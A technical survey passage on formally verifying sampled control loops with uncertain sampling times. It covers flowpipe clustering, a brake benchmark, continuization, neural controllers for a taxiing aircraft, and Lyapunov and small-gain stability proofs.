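The second jump happens between 1.9 and 2.1. The gap between the jumps ranges from 0.8, if the first is late and the second early, to 1.2 in the opposite case. The clustered set does not record which state belongs to which jump time, so the calculation must combine every state with every gap. The computed state just before the second jump therefore ranges from 6.657e^(−1.2) = 2.005 to 8.131e^(−0.8) = 3.654. Doubling gives a range from 4.010 to 7.307 just after the jump.

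The true range is much narrower. Doubling and decay give the same result in either order, so between the two jumps x equals 20e^(−t), no matter when the first jump happened. Just after the second jump x equals 40e^(−t), which lies between 4.898 and 5.983.

| Moment | True range of x | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first jump | 6.657 to 8.131 | 6.657 to 8.131 |
| Just after the second jump | 4.898 to 5.983 | 4.010 to 7.307 |
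| Just after the tenth jump | 0.421 to 0.514 | 0.070 to 3.108 |

The excess comes from combining states with time gaps that cannot follow them. A state of 8.131 requires a first jump at 0.9, so at least 1.0 time units must pass before the second jump, but the calculation also pairs that state with a gap of 0.8.

The published pseudocode does not quite match this calculation. After the first jump, it extends the window upwards to a gap of 1.2 but leaves the lower end at 0.9. The resulting range for the toy system, 4.010 to 6.612, still contains every true state, but the pseudocode can miss states in other systems. For example, if x follows x′ = 1 and each jump sets it to zero, x can be 0.8 just before the second jump, but the pseudocode computes only values from 0.9 to 1.2. Extending the window downwards by the same amount corrects the error.

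### The cost of separate branches and of clustering

A tool could avoid the impossible combinations by starting a separate flowpipe from each slice in the window. With a step of 0.05, the toy system's first window contains four slices, so there would be four flowpipes, each with the time of the first jump known to within 0.05. However, each of these would pass through five slices in which the second jump could happen, giving 20 flowpipes after two jumps and 100 after three. In the brake experiment below, the window is 11 slices long at a step of 10⁻⁸ s and there are 1,001 jumps, so this method would produce more than 10^1,000 flowpipes.

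Clustering keeps the number of flowpipes at one per jump, but it loses precision in two ways. First, it loses the link between state and jump time, as the toy system shows. The second loss occurs only with several variables, when the slices in a window follow a curve through the state space and a simple shape that encloses them all also contains states on either side of the curve. Forets and colleagues use zonotopes, which are sums of line segments around a centre point. They mention that a tool could merge the slices into several sets, which would fit more closely. But even two sets per jump would double the number of flowpipes at each jump, unless the tool merged them again later.

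### Results for an electro-mechanical brake

The main experiment uses a brake model that Strathmann and Oehlerking published in 2015. An electric motor pushes a caliper towards the position x₀ = 5 cm, where the brake makes contact. A PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) sets the motor's voltage. At each sample, it stores the current error, x₀ − x, and adds this error times the nominal period to a running sum. Both values stay constant until the next sample.

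*ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff, 2026) gives a period of 0.1 ms and an analysis time of 0.1 s for the competition version of this benchmark. Each sample can come up to 0.01 microseconds early or 0.1 microseconds late, so the timing error is at most 0.1% of the period. Forets and colleagues use the same jitter and measure precision by the width of the computed range at the end of the analysis. The table shows their results for the motor current when all the plant's parameters are known exactly.

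| Step | Width without jitter | Run time | Width with jitter | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ s | 13.707 | 0.231 s | 54.71 | 0.229 s |
| 10⁻⁸ s | 1.369 | 1.08 s | 17.75 | 0.979 s |
| 10⁻⁹ s | 0.137 | 17.0 s | 16.56 | 21.1 s |

Without jitter, a step ten times shorter makes the range ten times narrower, because the algorithm applies the reset to a single slice and a shorter slice covers less of the plant's motion. With jitter, reducing the step from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ s narrows the range by only 7%. The final width of 16.56 is about 121 times the width without jitter, and the window is 110 steps long, so the result is roughly what a single slice as long as the window would give. Shorter steps cannot improve on this, because they do not shorten the window.

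Fixed timing has a larger advantage than the table shows. When the exact instant of a jump is known, the tool can compute the states at that instant instead of using a whole slice. For this model, the calculation is exact apart from rounding. With a step of 10⁻⁸ s, this method reduces the final width from 1.369 to 0.00000978 and takes 1.15 seconds. It does not apply with jitter, because there is no single instant at which to compute the states.

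Jitter hardly affects the run time, because clustering leaves one flowpipe per sample with or without it, but it does weaken the guarantee. Using a time step of 10⁻⁸ s, Forets and colleagues prove that the caliper stays within 2 mm of x₀ from 85.8 ms onwards without jitter and from 90.1 ms with it. Both times are far later than the 23 ms that the original requirement allows for contact. Neither Forets and colleagues nor Strathmann and Oehlerking verified that requirement for this simplified model.

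Jitter causes more trouble when the plant's parameters are uncertain. Forets and colleagues first vary one combined parameter. Without jitter, the simplest zonotopes give a final width of 137.25, and tripling the number of line segments reduces it to 2.94. With jitter, the simplest zonotopes give a slightly larger width of 154.21, but adding line segments does not reduce it. Reducing it would require a close-fitting zonotope around all the slices in the window, a problem they leave open. When they vary all seven physical parameters by about 1%, verification succeeds without jitter if the zonotopes have enough line segments, but fails with jitter.

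Wide ranges can still be enough to prove a simple safety property. In the 2026 competition, the task was to prove that the caliper never reaches x₀ during the 0.1 s. Althoff reports that JuliaReach, which uses the algorithm of Forets and colleagues, did this in 0.10 s without jitter and 0.17 s with it. CORA, which intersects the flowpipe with the guard as it would for other hybrid automata, took 22.66 s and 32.07 s. With uncertain parameters as well as jitter, the task covered only the first 0.08 s, and JuliaReach and CORA took 16.99 s and 52.20 s respectively.

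### The comparison with a 48,100-second analysis

Forets and colleagues describe their method as up to 5,000 times faster than previous work. This figure comes from comparing their run with one uncertain parameter, which took about 9 seconds, to Strathmann and Oehlerking's analysis with the tool Flow*, which took 48,100 seconds.

Besides using different algorithms for jumps, the two analyses treat the brake model differently. The Flow* analysis used a method for nonlinear plants and did not exploit the model's linearity. It also treated the uncertain parameter as an additional state variable, which makes the computation larger. Forets and colleagues store the parameter as an interval in the matrix A, so further uncertain parameters add no complexity.

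Althoff notes that the timing models also differ, with a drifting clock in the original linear model and a periodic clock with jitter in the newer one. The 9-second run has no jitter and uses the simplest zonotopes, with a final width of 137.25. The more precise runs took 37 to 40 seconds. The speed-up helps an engineer analysing this brake, but most of it probably comes from exploiting linearity, and it is not evidence of how much computation time uncertain sampling times add.

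### Whether the problem was new

Gaukler and Ulbrich's benchmark of May 2019 contains periodic time-triggered systems with uncertain jump times. SpaceEx computed finite reachable sets for some of them, including a one-dimensional loop with small and with medium timing variation. A year later, Forets and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge and surprise, nobody had studied this kind of system before, which is wrong if taken literally.

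Other earlier work comes close. *Formal analysis of timing effects on closed-loop properties of control software* (Frehse, Hamann and colleagues, 2015) criticises control theory for usually assuming sampling without jitter, but Gaukler classifies its reachability analysis as being for controllers that sometimes miss an execution and otherwise have ideal timing. Gaukler's thesis also lists two specialised methods for computing reachable sets of sampled control loops, by Al Khatib and colleagues (2016) and by el Hakim and Bekooij (2018). Al Khatib and colleagues' method belongs to research on timing contracts, which specify when a controller may sample and act.

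Jumps in time windows also occur in an older benchmark, a platoon of three vehicles that lose contact with each other at uncertain times. The clock returns to zero at each jump, so the timing errors accumulate. Althoff reports that CORA needed 162 seconds to prove that the vehicles always keep a minimum distance, while JuliaReach has no result for this version.

Separating the clock from the state was not new either. Forets and colleagues cite one tool that already did so and an algorithm that combined the separation with clustering. Their contribution, which is narrower than the claim, is a fast algorithm for jitter around a periodic clock. It works with different kinds of sets and flowpipe methods, and they show that it can handle about a thousand jumps.

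### Replacing the reset with a neural network

The model can include a neural controller by making the command u an extra state that stays constant between samples. The reset then becomes u := N(x), where N is the network. The algorithm's first operation does not change, even for a nonlinear plant, because the windows still depend only on the clock.

Gaukler warned in 2020 that extending a specialised reachability method from linear to nonlinear systems could take months to years of coding and research. The algorithm of Forets and colleagues avoids part of this work because it accepts any flowpipe method, but they did not test it on nonlinear plants. A neural network controller would also require replacing the reset, which uses a fixed matrix to map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. The replacement would have to enclose the network's outputs for every state in the window.

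A tool could cluster the slices and evaluate the network once on the result, or evaluate the network on each slice and then cluster. Evaluating first gives tighter bounds because the network's inputs vary less within a slice, but it takes more computation. At a step of 10⁻⁸ s, a controller with the brake's timing would need about 11,000 network evaluations instead of 1,001, although the evaluations within one window can run in parallel.

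The enclosure also has to preserve the links between sampling time, state and command. Consider again the plant x′ = u with a network that computes u = −x, a period of 0.5 seconds and initial states between −1 and 1. The first sample is at time zero, and every later one can be 0.05 seconds early or late. The size of the computed range at the third sample depends on which links the tool keeps:

| What the tool keeps | Largest distance from zero at the third sample |
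|---|---|
| All links | 0.276 |
| Link between state and command only | 0.33 |
| No links | 0.88 |

At the second sample, the state is at most 0.55 from zero, and the next sample comes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds later. If the tool keeps the relation u = −x but discards the time of the second sample, the largest value at the third sample is 0.55 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.33. If it also discards the relation, it must include the case where x = 0.55 and u = 0.55, which gives 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.88. In later periods, the computed range grows by 60% per sample without the relation and shrinks by at least 40% per sample with it. Discarding the sampling time therefore makes the bound less precise here but does not prevent a proof.

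A simple way to keep most of the link is to evaluate the network only for the nominal sampling time and add an error bound. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proves a suitable bound, though only for periodic sampling. Suppose the state moves at speed at most α, and a change in the controller's input changes its output by at most β times as much. Then after a time Δ, a held command differs from the command for the current state by at most βαΔ. A measurement error of at most ε adds up to βε, and the total never exceeds twice the largest possible command.

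The same reasoning applies to a window of ±ζ. The command at the actual sampling time differs from the command at the nominal time by at most βαζ. In the example, α and β are both 1, so the error is at most 0.05. For a trained network, the known bound on β may be much larger, and the error bound grows in proportion. The method fails for networks that choose from a list of commands, because their output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input.

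Taylor models could keep all three links. A tool such as POLAR-Express already represents the state as a polynomial in the initial state, and it could include each timing error as a further variable. In the toy system of Forets and colleagues, the first timing error would then cancel out, as it does in reality. However, every sample would add a variable. A polynomial of degree 3 in four variables has up to 35 terms, but after 50 samples it could have 29,260. The tool would have to move the oldest timing errors into the error interval, which should lose little precision if the effects of past disturbances on the loop fade quickly.

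### Related work from 2025 and 2026

No published method from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute reachable sets for a neural controller that samples at uncertain times within a window. Ma and colleagues allow irregular sampling but prove only stability, while *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* computes reachable sets but keeps the control intervals fixed.

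Two other works address variable timing without neural networks. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) introduces a type of invariant set for discrete-time systems whose controllers sample at varying rates. It leaves the design of controllers that safely adapt their own sampling rate to future work. Schwarzmann and Lunze design linear controllers that remain stable under every jitter sequence within a chosen bound. Controllers designed for a larger bound tolerate more jitter but perform worse when the timing is perfect.

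CORA and JuliaReach already contain most of the necessary parts. Both verified the brake with jitter in the 2026 competition for linear systems, and both took part in that year's competition for neural controllers, which Sasaki and colleagues describe. But the neural benchmarks have fixed control periods, so the competition does not yet test neural controllers with jitter.

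## Replacing the sampled controller with a continuous one

Continuization removes a sampled controller's jumps from the model, which avoids the error that builds up at them. It treats the controller as responding to the plant at every instant, and adds an uncertain error to the command, large enough to cover the effect of sampling. This leaves an ordinary differential equation with a bounded disturbance, which flowpipe tools handle much better.

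The technique comes from the analysis of fast-switching electric circuits. Bak and Johnson (2015), in *Periodically-Scheduled Controller Analysis Using Hybrid Systems Reachability and Continuization*, applied it to sampled control loops. Their first example, a point moving along a line, also appears in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). The controller sets the point's acceleration to 10(1 − x) − 3v, where x is the position and v the speed, and updates it exactly 200 times a second. In simulations the point settles at x = 1, but the reachable sets that SpaceEx and Flow* computed kept growing. Bak and Johnson attribute the growth to the error that the tools add at each jump.

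### The size of the error

Suppose the controller computes u = g(x) and has a Lipschitz constant L, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two states x and y. Suppose also that the state never moves faster than V. At time t, the command in force comes from a measurement taken at some earlier time s. If that measurement is at most h old, then

|g(x(s)) − g(x(t))| ≤ L·|x(s) − x(t)| ≤ L·V·(t − s) ≤ LVh.

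The held command therefore equals the command for the current state plus an error w, and the plant follows

x′ = f(x, g(x) + w), with |w| ≤ LVh.

The bound is the same product that Wu and colleagues use for periodic sampling. A tool that analyses this equation lets w take any allowed value at any moment, so it covers every motion of the sampled loop and many others.

For the moving point, L is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. The state is the point's position and speed. It changes fastest at the start, when the point is at rest at x = 0 and accelerates at 10 units, so V is about 10. With a period of 5 ms, the error is at most 10.4 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.52, or about 5% of the initial command.

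LVh is calculated as if the state moved in the direction that changes the command most. Bak and Johnson instead bound how fast the command itself changes, which is often better. For the moving point, g(x) changes by about 30 units per second at the start, so the error is only about 0.15.

### Why the bound covers irregular sampling

The derivation's only assumption about timing is that no command in force relies on a measurement older than h. Within that limit, samples can occur at any time and at unequal intervals. A single analysis therefore covers every permitted sequence of early and late samples, including the alternating ones that can destabilise a loop. The table gives h for several kinds of timing and the resulting bound for the moving point.

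| Timing, with a nominal period T of 5 ms | Greatest age h | LVh |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | T = 5 ms | 0.52 |
| Drift, each interval up to 0.5 ms too long | 5.5 ms | 0.57 |
| Jitter of ±0.5 ms | 6 ms | 0.63 |
| Exact, but single updates may fail | 2T = 10 ms | 1.04 |
| Measurement at the start of each period, command at its end | 2T = 10 ms | 1.04 |
| Measurement and command together, at any moment in each period | 2T = 10 ms | 1.04 |

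The last two rows give timing models that Bak and Johnson propose for real-time operating systems, which often guarantee only that a task will run at some point in each period. In the last row, the controller may run at the start of one period and the end of the next, so almost two periods can pass between updates.

If the sensor and the actuator have separate time windows, each adds its own error. Gaukler's thesis describes an extension to this case for linear loops, based on a master's thesis by Jiapeng Wu. Each error is proportional to the device's "maximum data age" (Gaukler's term), which is 1.5 periods if the device's timing can vary by up to half a period either way. Acting earlier or measuring later reduces the age. The derivation is less rigorous than the rest of Gaukler's thesis, and Gaukler leaves a full proof to future work.

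### A bound that depends on itself

The bound on the error depends on the plant's speed, which depends on the command, which includes the error. The solution is to guess a bound, analyse the continuous model assuming that bound, and check that the result confirms the guess.

As an example, the plant x′ = u has the controller u = −x, a sampling period of 0.1 seconds and initial states between −1 and 1. If we guess that the error w is at most 0.12, then x′ = −x + w points inwards at both ends of this range, so the state stays inside it and moves at a speed of at most 1.12. The error is then at most 1.12 × 0.1 = 0.112, which is below 0.12, so the guess holds. A guess of 0.1 would fail because it gives an error bound of 0.11.

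Gaukler proves that this reasoning is valid if the assumptions also hold in a thin margin around the guessed set. Without the margin it can be circular, because the trajectories of a model that is correct only inside the set might have no way to continue at the edge. They would then end there and appear to confirm the guess, even if the real state left the set.

The check needs fast sampling. No guess passes it with a period of 0.5 seconds, which earlier examples with this plant used, although the sampled loop is stable for any period below 2 seconds. The check is this strict partly because it treats the state and the error as unrelated when computing the speed. The held command is the negative of an earlier state, so its magnitude cannot exceed 1 while the state stays in range. Using this fact would extend the method to periods of almost 1 second.

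No refinement helps if the loop is unstable under continuous feedback. The model always allows w = 0, which is continuous feedback, so the computed set must include the unstable motion. The method therefore cannot verify the loop that Fiter and colleagues describe, which needs the delay from sampling to be stable.

Another drawback is that the computed range does not shrink to zero. In the example with a period of 0.1 seconds, the real state tends to zero, but the computed range only shrinks towards ±0.112, because the model allows an error of that size forever. Gaukler points to a remedy in Bak and Johnson's paper, which is to restart the analysis with a smaller error bound after some time. After three seconds the range is about ±0.16, and the plant then moves much more slowly, so the error bound falls to about 0.02.

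### What happens without the error term

Leaving out the error term and verifying the loop as if the controller were continuous can make an unstable loop appear stable. Gaukler gives a simple example. The plant is x′ = 3u and the controller is again u = −x, with a period of 1 second. With continuous feedback, x′ = −3x, and the state loses 95% of its value every second. With sampling, a state of 1 leads to a command of −1, which moves the state by −3 before the next sample, so the state at successive samples is 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. A proof that the continuous loop is stable is correct but doesn't apply to the sampled loop. Because the sampled loop is unstable, no guess passes the check when the error term is included.

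Gaukler used this example to correct Bak and Johnson's published lemma. Read literally, the lemma takes the limit on how fast the command changes from the error-free continuous loop. In this example, that would give a finite error bound, so the diverging loop would seem to stay bounded. Bak and Johnson's own examples take the limit from the model that includes the error, so Gaukler considers the lemma's wording a slip.

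A second correction limits which controllers the method can handle. Bak and Johnson allow the new command to depend on the previous one, but Gaukler shows that the method can then fail. A controller that adds up past errors, for example, adds one term per sample, so its sum would grow infinitely fast if it sampled continuously. Gaukler's alternative draws a straight line between successive controller states. If the controller updates its state by zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, xₖ), the continuous version follows

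z′ = (F(z, x) − z)/T

plus a bounded error. This is the method that made two simplified quadcopter examples easy for SpaceEx. It found no valid error bound for a full PI controller, even with a period of 1 ms, because part of that controller's command responds to the latest measurement directly.

Ordinary neural controllers have no memory, so the simpler version applies to them. Bak and Johnson require the control law to be differentiable, and a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks. However, the derivation of LVh needs only a Lipschitz constant.

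### Verifying a neural controller in continuous time

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies the limiting case in which a neural controller acts at every instant. Because the command changes continuously, a flowpipe tool needs a formula for it that can be inserted into the differential equation, and evaluating the network once per period is not enough. A network with several layers is too complicated to use as that formula.

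Their solution is to replace the network with many simple formulas, each valid in a small part of the state space. They divide the state space into rectangular cells and carry out these steps for each one:

1. Simulate random trajectories that start in the cell and last for one time step. Draw a region around their start and end points, and enlarge it by a safety margin.
2. Fit a linear formula, Ax + b, to the network's outputs in this region. The largest deviations of the network from the formula, above and below, become an uncertainty U.
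3. Use CORA to compute every state that the plant can reach from the cell in one time step under the command Ax + b + U.
4. Check that all states during the step, and not just those at its end, lie inside the region. If they do not, enlarge the region and start again.

The containment check in step 4 deals with the same kind of circularity as before. The linear formula is valid only in the region, but sizing the region requires an analysis that uses the formula. The region's size is therefore first guessed from simulations, and the check then confirms or rejects the guess.

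The results form a graph, with an arrow from each cell to every cell the plant might be in one step later. To prove that the system stays safe, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues start from the unsafe cells and follow the arrows backwards. Any cell they do not reach is safe for an unlimited time, because no chain of arrows leads from it to an unsafe cell. Following the arrows forwards shows where the system ends up.

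### The taxiing aircraft

The test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a camera on its wing. Its state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, which follow

p′ = 5 sin θ, θ′ = tan φ,

where φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from the camera image, and the controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with angles in degrees.

Because a proof cannot cover all possible photographs of a runway, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues follow earlier work and use a second network to generate the image from p, θ and two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. The images have only 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. Together the two networks form one seven-layer ReLU network whose inputs are the state and the two extra values. Any guarantee therefore applies to the generated images, and extends to real ones only as far as the generator is accurate.

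Splitting each state variable into 128 divisions gives 16,384 cells. For comparison, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed controllers with a fixed frequency, using a version of their method that gives each cell a constant range of commands. The table shows the share of cells from which the analysis finds that the aircraft always stays on the runway.

| Control frequency | Verifiable cells |
|---|---|
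| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with U enlarged by 10% | 83% |

They also checked whether the aircraft approaches the centre line when it starts up to 9 m away with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The computed set spreads out as the fixed frequency rises, but with continuous control it shrinks to a small area around the centre.

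### Why faster control looked worse

A controller that updates more often normally steers better because it uses newer measurements. The fall from 90% to 0% comes from the analysis. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that each control period adds some abstraction error, and a higher frequency means more periods in the same time.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the 128 divisions of p span 20 m, so each cell is 0.16 m wide. An aircraft with a heading error of 10 degrees moves 0.87 m sideways in a second. At 1 Hz, the graph rounds this up to at most six cells, or 0.94 m. At 100 Hz, the aircraft moves less than 1 cm per period, but some states still cross into the next cell, and the graph then allows the aircraft to be anywhere in that cell. After one second (100 periods), it allows a drift of 100 cells, or almost 16 m.

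In a hundredth of a second the aircraft turns by at most about a tenth of a degree, which is too little to move every state out of its heading cell. The graph therefore contains paths on which the heading cell never changes while the position drifts by one cell per period. These paths lead off the runway however well the controller steers.

With continuous control, the linear formula lets the steering respond within a time step, so the steps can stay long and there are fewer roundings. This also means the table does not rank the controllers by safety. A cell that fails verification may still be safe, and the 1 Hz controller may do better than the continuous one only because of the analysis.

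The fixed-frequency method here is also fairly coarse, since it keeps only the cell at the end of each period. Tools that keep the link between states and commands over many periods might do better at 100 Hz. However, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite other work, also involving Bak, that tried to reduce the abstraction error and still verified less of the state space at higher frequencies.

### The unproved bounds

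The 84% figure assumes that the network deviates from the linear formula by at most U at every state in the region. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this with two network verifiers, α-β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools could not decide about 80% of the cells (some 13,000). Most runs of α-β-CROWN hit the time limit, even after it was raised to 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors.

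The researchers suspect that the form of the question caused the problem. Network verifiers usually check whether the output stays within fixed limits, but here the limits, Ax + b + U, change with the input. To pose the question, they had to add connections that carry the network's inputs to its output.

Most of the cells that the verifiers settled passed, but in a few the network exceeded the assumed limits by about 5%. The run with U enlarged by 10% allows for deviations of that size and still gives 83%. This makes the result more plausible but does not prove it for the unsettled cells. Errors in a few cells could also affect the results for others, because a missing arrow can hide unsafe paths that start in many other cells. The fixed-frequency percentages appear to rest on the same kind of estimate, so they are not full proofs either.

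### From continuous control back to sampled control

Even if every bound were proved, the result would hold only for a controller that acts continuously, which no digital controller does. U covers the difference between the network and the linear formula but not the effect of sampling. immrax has the same gap, as the competition's single pendulum showed.

The linear formulas would make the missing term fairly easy to add. A command computed from an earlier state x(s) lies within U of Ax(s) + b, which differs from Ax(t) + b by at most ‖A‖Vh. The analysis could therefore widen U by ‖A‖Vh without using the network's Lipschitz constant, which can be very large. The region around each cell would also have to include states from up to h before the step begins.

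For the taxiing aircraft, the extra error could be small. If the network estimated p and θ perfectly, the steering command for the current state would change by at most 5.6 degrees per second for positions within 9 m and headings within 10 degrees. Sampling at 100 Hz would then add an error of at most about 0.06 degrees to a command that can be as large as 11 degrees, and the same bound would cover irregular samples with gaps of up to 10 ms. At 1 Hz the error could reach 5.6 degrees, which is probably too much for a useful result.

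ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that the frequency of real controllers is not perfectly fixed or infinite, and they leave variable frequency to future work. Nobody seems to have followed this up directly yet.

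## Stability proofs for every allowed sampling sequence

One way to prove stability is to find a quantity that decreases from each sample to the next, whatever the allowed interval between them. The state then tends to zero for every sequence of allowed intervals, without any need to list the sequences or follow sets of states through time. Most research on this approach concerns linear loops, but two works from 2025 apply similar reasoning to neural controllers.

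### One function for all intervals

The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every state except zero. The states with V(x) ≤ c fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. In a linear loop with the sampled map xₖ₊₁ = M(hₖ)xₖ, V falls at every sample if

M(h)ᵀPM(h) − P is negative definite for every allowed interval h.

This means that V(M(h)x) < V(x) for every nonzero state x. Such a V is called a common quadratic Lyapunov function because the same P must satisfy the condition for all intervals. Zhang's loop, which is stable at two constant periods but not when they alternate, has a suitable P for each period but no single P for both.

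The plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x has M(h) = 1 − h, so P = 1 works for every interval between 0 and 2 seconds. For larger systems, a computer has to search for P. For any single h, the condition is a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that standard solvers handle well. But a range of intervals contains infinitely many values of h, and a solver can take only finitely many.

Checking a grid of values is not enough, because the loop may misbehave between them. Fiter and colleagues' loop, for example, is stable at 1.5 and 3 seconds but unstable at 2.1. A proof therefore needs a bound on how much M(h) can change between grid points. Let ‖M‖ₚ be the largest factor by which M can increase √V. The condition above then says that ‖M(h)‖ₚ < 1. The derivative of M(h) is e^(Ah)(A + BK), so if G bounds the norm of this derivative and the grid points are d apart, every allowed interval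 satisfies

‖M(h)‖ₚ ≤ (largest value on the grid) + Gd/2.

In the simple example, G is 1. For sampling intervals from 0.1 to 1.9 seconds, the largest value on the grid is 0.9. A grid spacing of 0.1 seconds gives a total of 0.95, which proves stability. A spacing of 0.3 seconds gives 1.05, which does not prove stability, even though the loop is stable.

### Many sensors and actuators

A grid becomes impractical when each device has its own timing error. The three-axis quadcopter from Gaukler and Ulbrich's benchmark has three sensors and four propellers, so ten values for each timing error would give ten million combinations. Gaukler, Roppenecker and Ulbrich (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Multivariable Digital Control Systems with Uncertain Timing*, avoid this by splitting the map for one period into a sum:

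M(δ) = M(0) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(δᵢ) + Σⱼ Yⱼ(δⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(δⱼ − δᵢ).

M(0) is the map for perfect timing. Uᵢ depends on the timing error of actuator i, and Yⱼ depends on the timing error of sensor j. Wᵢⱼ depends on the difference between these two errors and accounts for the effect of actuator i on the reading of sensor j.

The sum needs no terms for groups of more than two devices. Within a period, a new command affects later readings but not other commands, and a reading affects no command until the next period. Any chain of three events therefore contains a pair with no influence between them, so the chain contributes zero. For the quadcopter, this leaves 4 + 3 + 12 = 19 terms besides M(0), each with a single unknown number.

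The loop is stable if ‖M(0)‖ₚ plus the largest possible norm of every other term is below 1. If the loop is stable with perfect timing, ‖M(0)‖ₚ is below 1 for some P, and the gap between it and 1 is the margin for timing errors. The other terms shrink to zero as the errors do, so every such loop tolerates some timing error, though possibly very little.

The search for P uses approximations, such as checking only eight extreme combinations of timing errors. These do not weaken the proof, because a separate check tests the final P against all allowed errors, using interval arithmetic to account for rounding. The table shows the results for the quadcopter, whose period is 10 ms.

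| Loop | Timing error | Bound on ‖M(δ)‖ₚ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis (C2) | ±1% of the period | 0.914 | proved stable in 1.6 s |
| Three axes (D2) | ±1% | 0.926 | proved stable in 98 s |
| Three axes | ±2% | 1.073 | no conclusion |
| Two separate copies of D2 | ±1% | 1.021 | no conclusion |
| Two separate copies of D2 | ±1% for actuators, ±0.1% for sensors | 0.979 | proved stable in 37 min |

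SpaceEx had failed on both C2 and D2. For D2, the bound of 0.926 means √V shrinks by at least 7.4% every 10 ms and falls below 0.05% of its initial value within a second. The result applies to a linearised quadcopter.

The fourth row shows the method's main weakness. Two copies of a stable loop that do not interact are also stable, but the method adds the timing effects of both copies. In general, it bounds each term separately and adds the worst cases, which may never occur together. The size of each term does give a rough idea of which sensor or actuator needs the most accurate timing, and Gaukler and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive ones priority.

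Gaukler's thesis also considers loops that can tolerate poor timing only for a while. It replaces the loop with a one-dimensional system that computes an upper bound on the state while the controller runs. Suppose, for instance, that √V shrinks by at least 10% in a well-timed period and grows by at most 20% in a badly timed one. Two good periods and one bad one then multiply √V by at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.972, so a scheduler that keeps to this ratio preserves stability. A proof that requires √V to decrease in every period would not allow the bad ones.

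### Timing contracts

A stability proof can also serve as a timing contract between control engineers, who guarantee that the loop works for all timing within stated limits, and software engineers, who guarantee that the computer stays within them. *Timing Contracts for Multi-Core Embedded Control Systems* (Al Khatib, Girard and Dang, 2018) uses contracts that set a minimum and maximum for both the interval between samples and the delay from a sample to the resulting command. Each command must take effect no later than the next sample.

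Some common timing contracts are special cases. In a "logical execution time" contract, every command takes effect exactly one period after its measurement, as in Clavière and colleagues' model. This fixes all the times, so an eigenvalue calculation determines whether the loop is stable. A "deadline" contract fixes the sampling times but lets the command arrive at any moment before a deadline.

The four-number contract describes jitter less precisely, because it limits only the gaps between samples. If each sample can be up to J late, the contract has to allow gaps of T + J, but it then allows every gap to be that long, which a clock with jitter could never produce. A proof for the contract therefore covers the clock with jitter, but the proof may fail because of sequences that only drift could cause.

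Al Khatib and colleagues test a contract with reachable sets instead of a Lyapunov function. They start with a bounded set around zero and compute every state the loop can reach at the next sample, under every allowed delay and interval. They repeat this until the latest set fits inside a smaller copy of an earlier one. Because the loop is linear, the same reduction then repeats, and every trajectory tends to zero.

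The reachability test allows the set of reachable states to have any shape and to grow at first, whereas a common quadratic Lyapunov function requires an ellipsoid that shrinks at every sample. Some linear loops are stable for every allowed sequence but have no such function. With exact sets, the reachability test would eventually succeed for every stable loop. In practice it uses overapproximations, so it too can fail to prove that a stable loop is stable.

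The limits can also be calculated. *Verification and Synthesis of Timing Contracts for Embedded Controllers*, a 2016 paper by the same three researchers, starts from a plant and a controller and computes contracts that guarantee stability. A loop that is stable under one contract is also stable under any stricter one, so each successful test covers all the stricter contracts too. The 2018 chapter then looks for a schedule that lets several controllers share processors without breaking any of their contracts.

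### Jitter as a bounded change to the plant

Schwarzmann and Lunze translate the problem into one that existing control-design software can solve. Their sampling intervals are (1 + ε)T, where ε can change at every sample but never exceeds a bound in either direction. They write the sampled plant as the plant for perfect timing plus a correction:

xₖ₊₁ = A₀xₖ + B₀uₖ + Δ(ε)·(xₖ, uₖ).

The matrix Δ(ε) contains the changes that the timing error causes in A₀ and B₀. Let δ be its largest possible norm. The correction disturbs the nominal loop, whose response changes the state and command, which in turn changes the next correction. If the nominal loop amplifies the correction by at most γ and

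δγ < 1,

each disturbance becomes weaker on its way round the loop. This is the small-gain test. Schwarzmann and Lunze prove that passing it also guarantees a common quadratic Lyapunov function, so the loop is stable for every allowed sequence, including between samples.

The controller does not need a measurement of the timing error. Schwarzmann and Käser had suggested adapting the design to each error if the computer can measure it, but the length of a sampling interval is known only after the interval ends.

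In the numerical example, the intervals can vary by 20%. The controller designed only for perfect timing, which became unstable when long and short intervals alternated, has δγ = 84.3, so the small-gain test does not guarantee stability. A second controller, designed with the test as a constraint, has δγ = 0.90 and responds about as quickly with perfect timing. A third controller also has a guaranteed limit on a weighted measure of the tracking error under jitter, but it responds more slowly.

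The test guarantees stability up to a variation of 22% for the second controller and 26% for the third. A search through repeating sequences found instability only at 41.5% and 58%. The true limits lie between these values, because the search may have missed worse sequences. The gap exists partly because the test covers every correction matrix with a norm up to δ, while jitter can produce only those determined by a single number ε.

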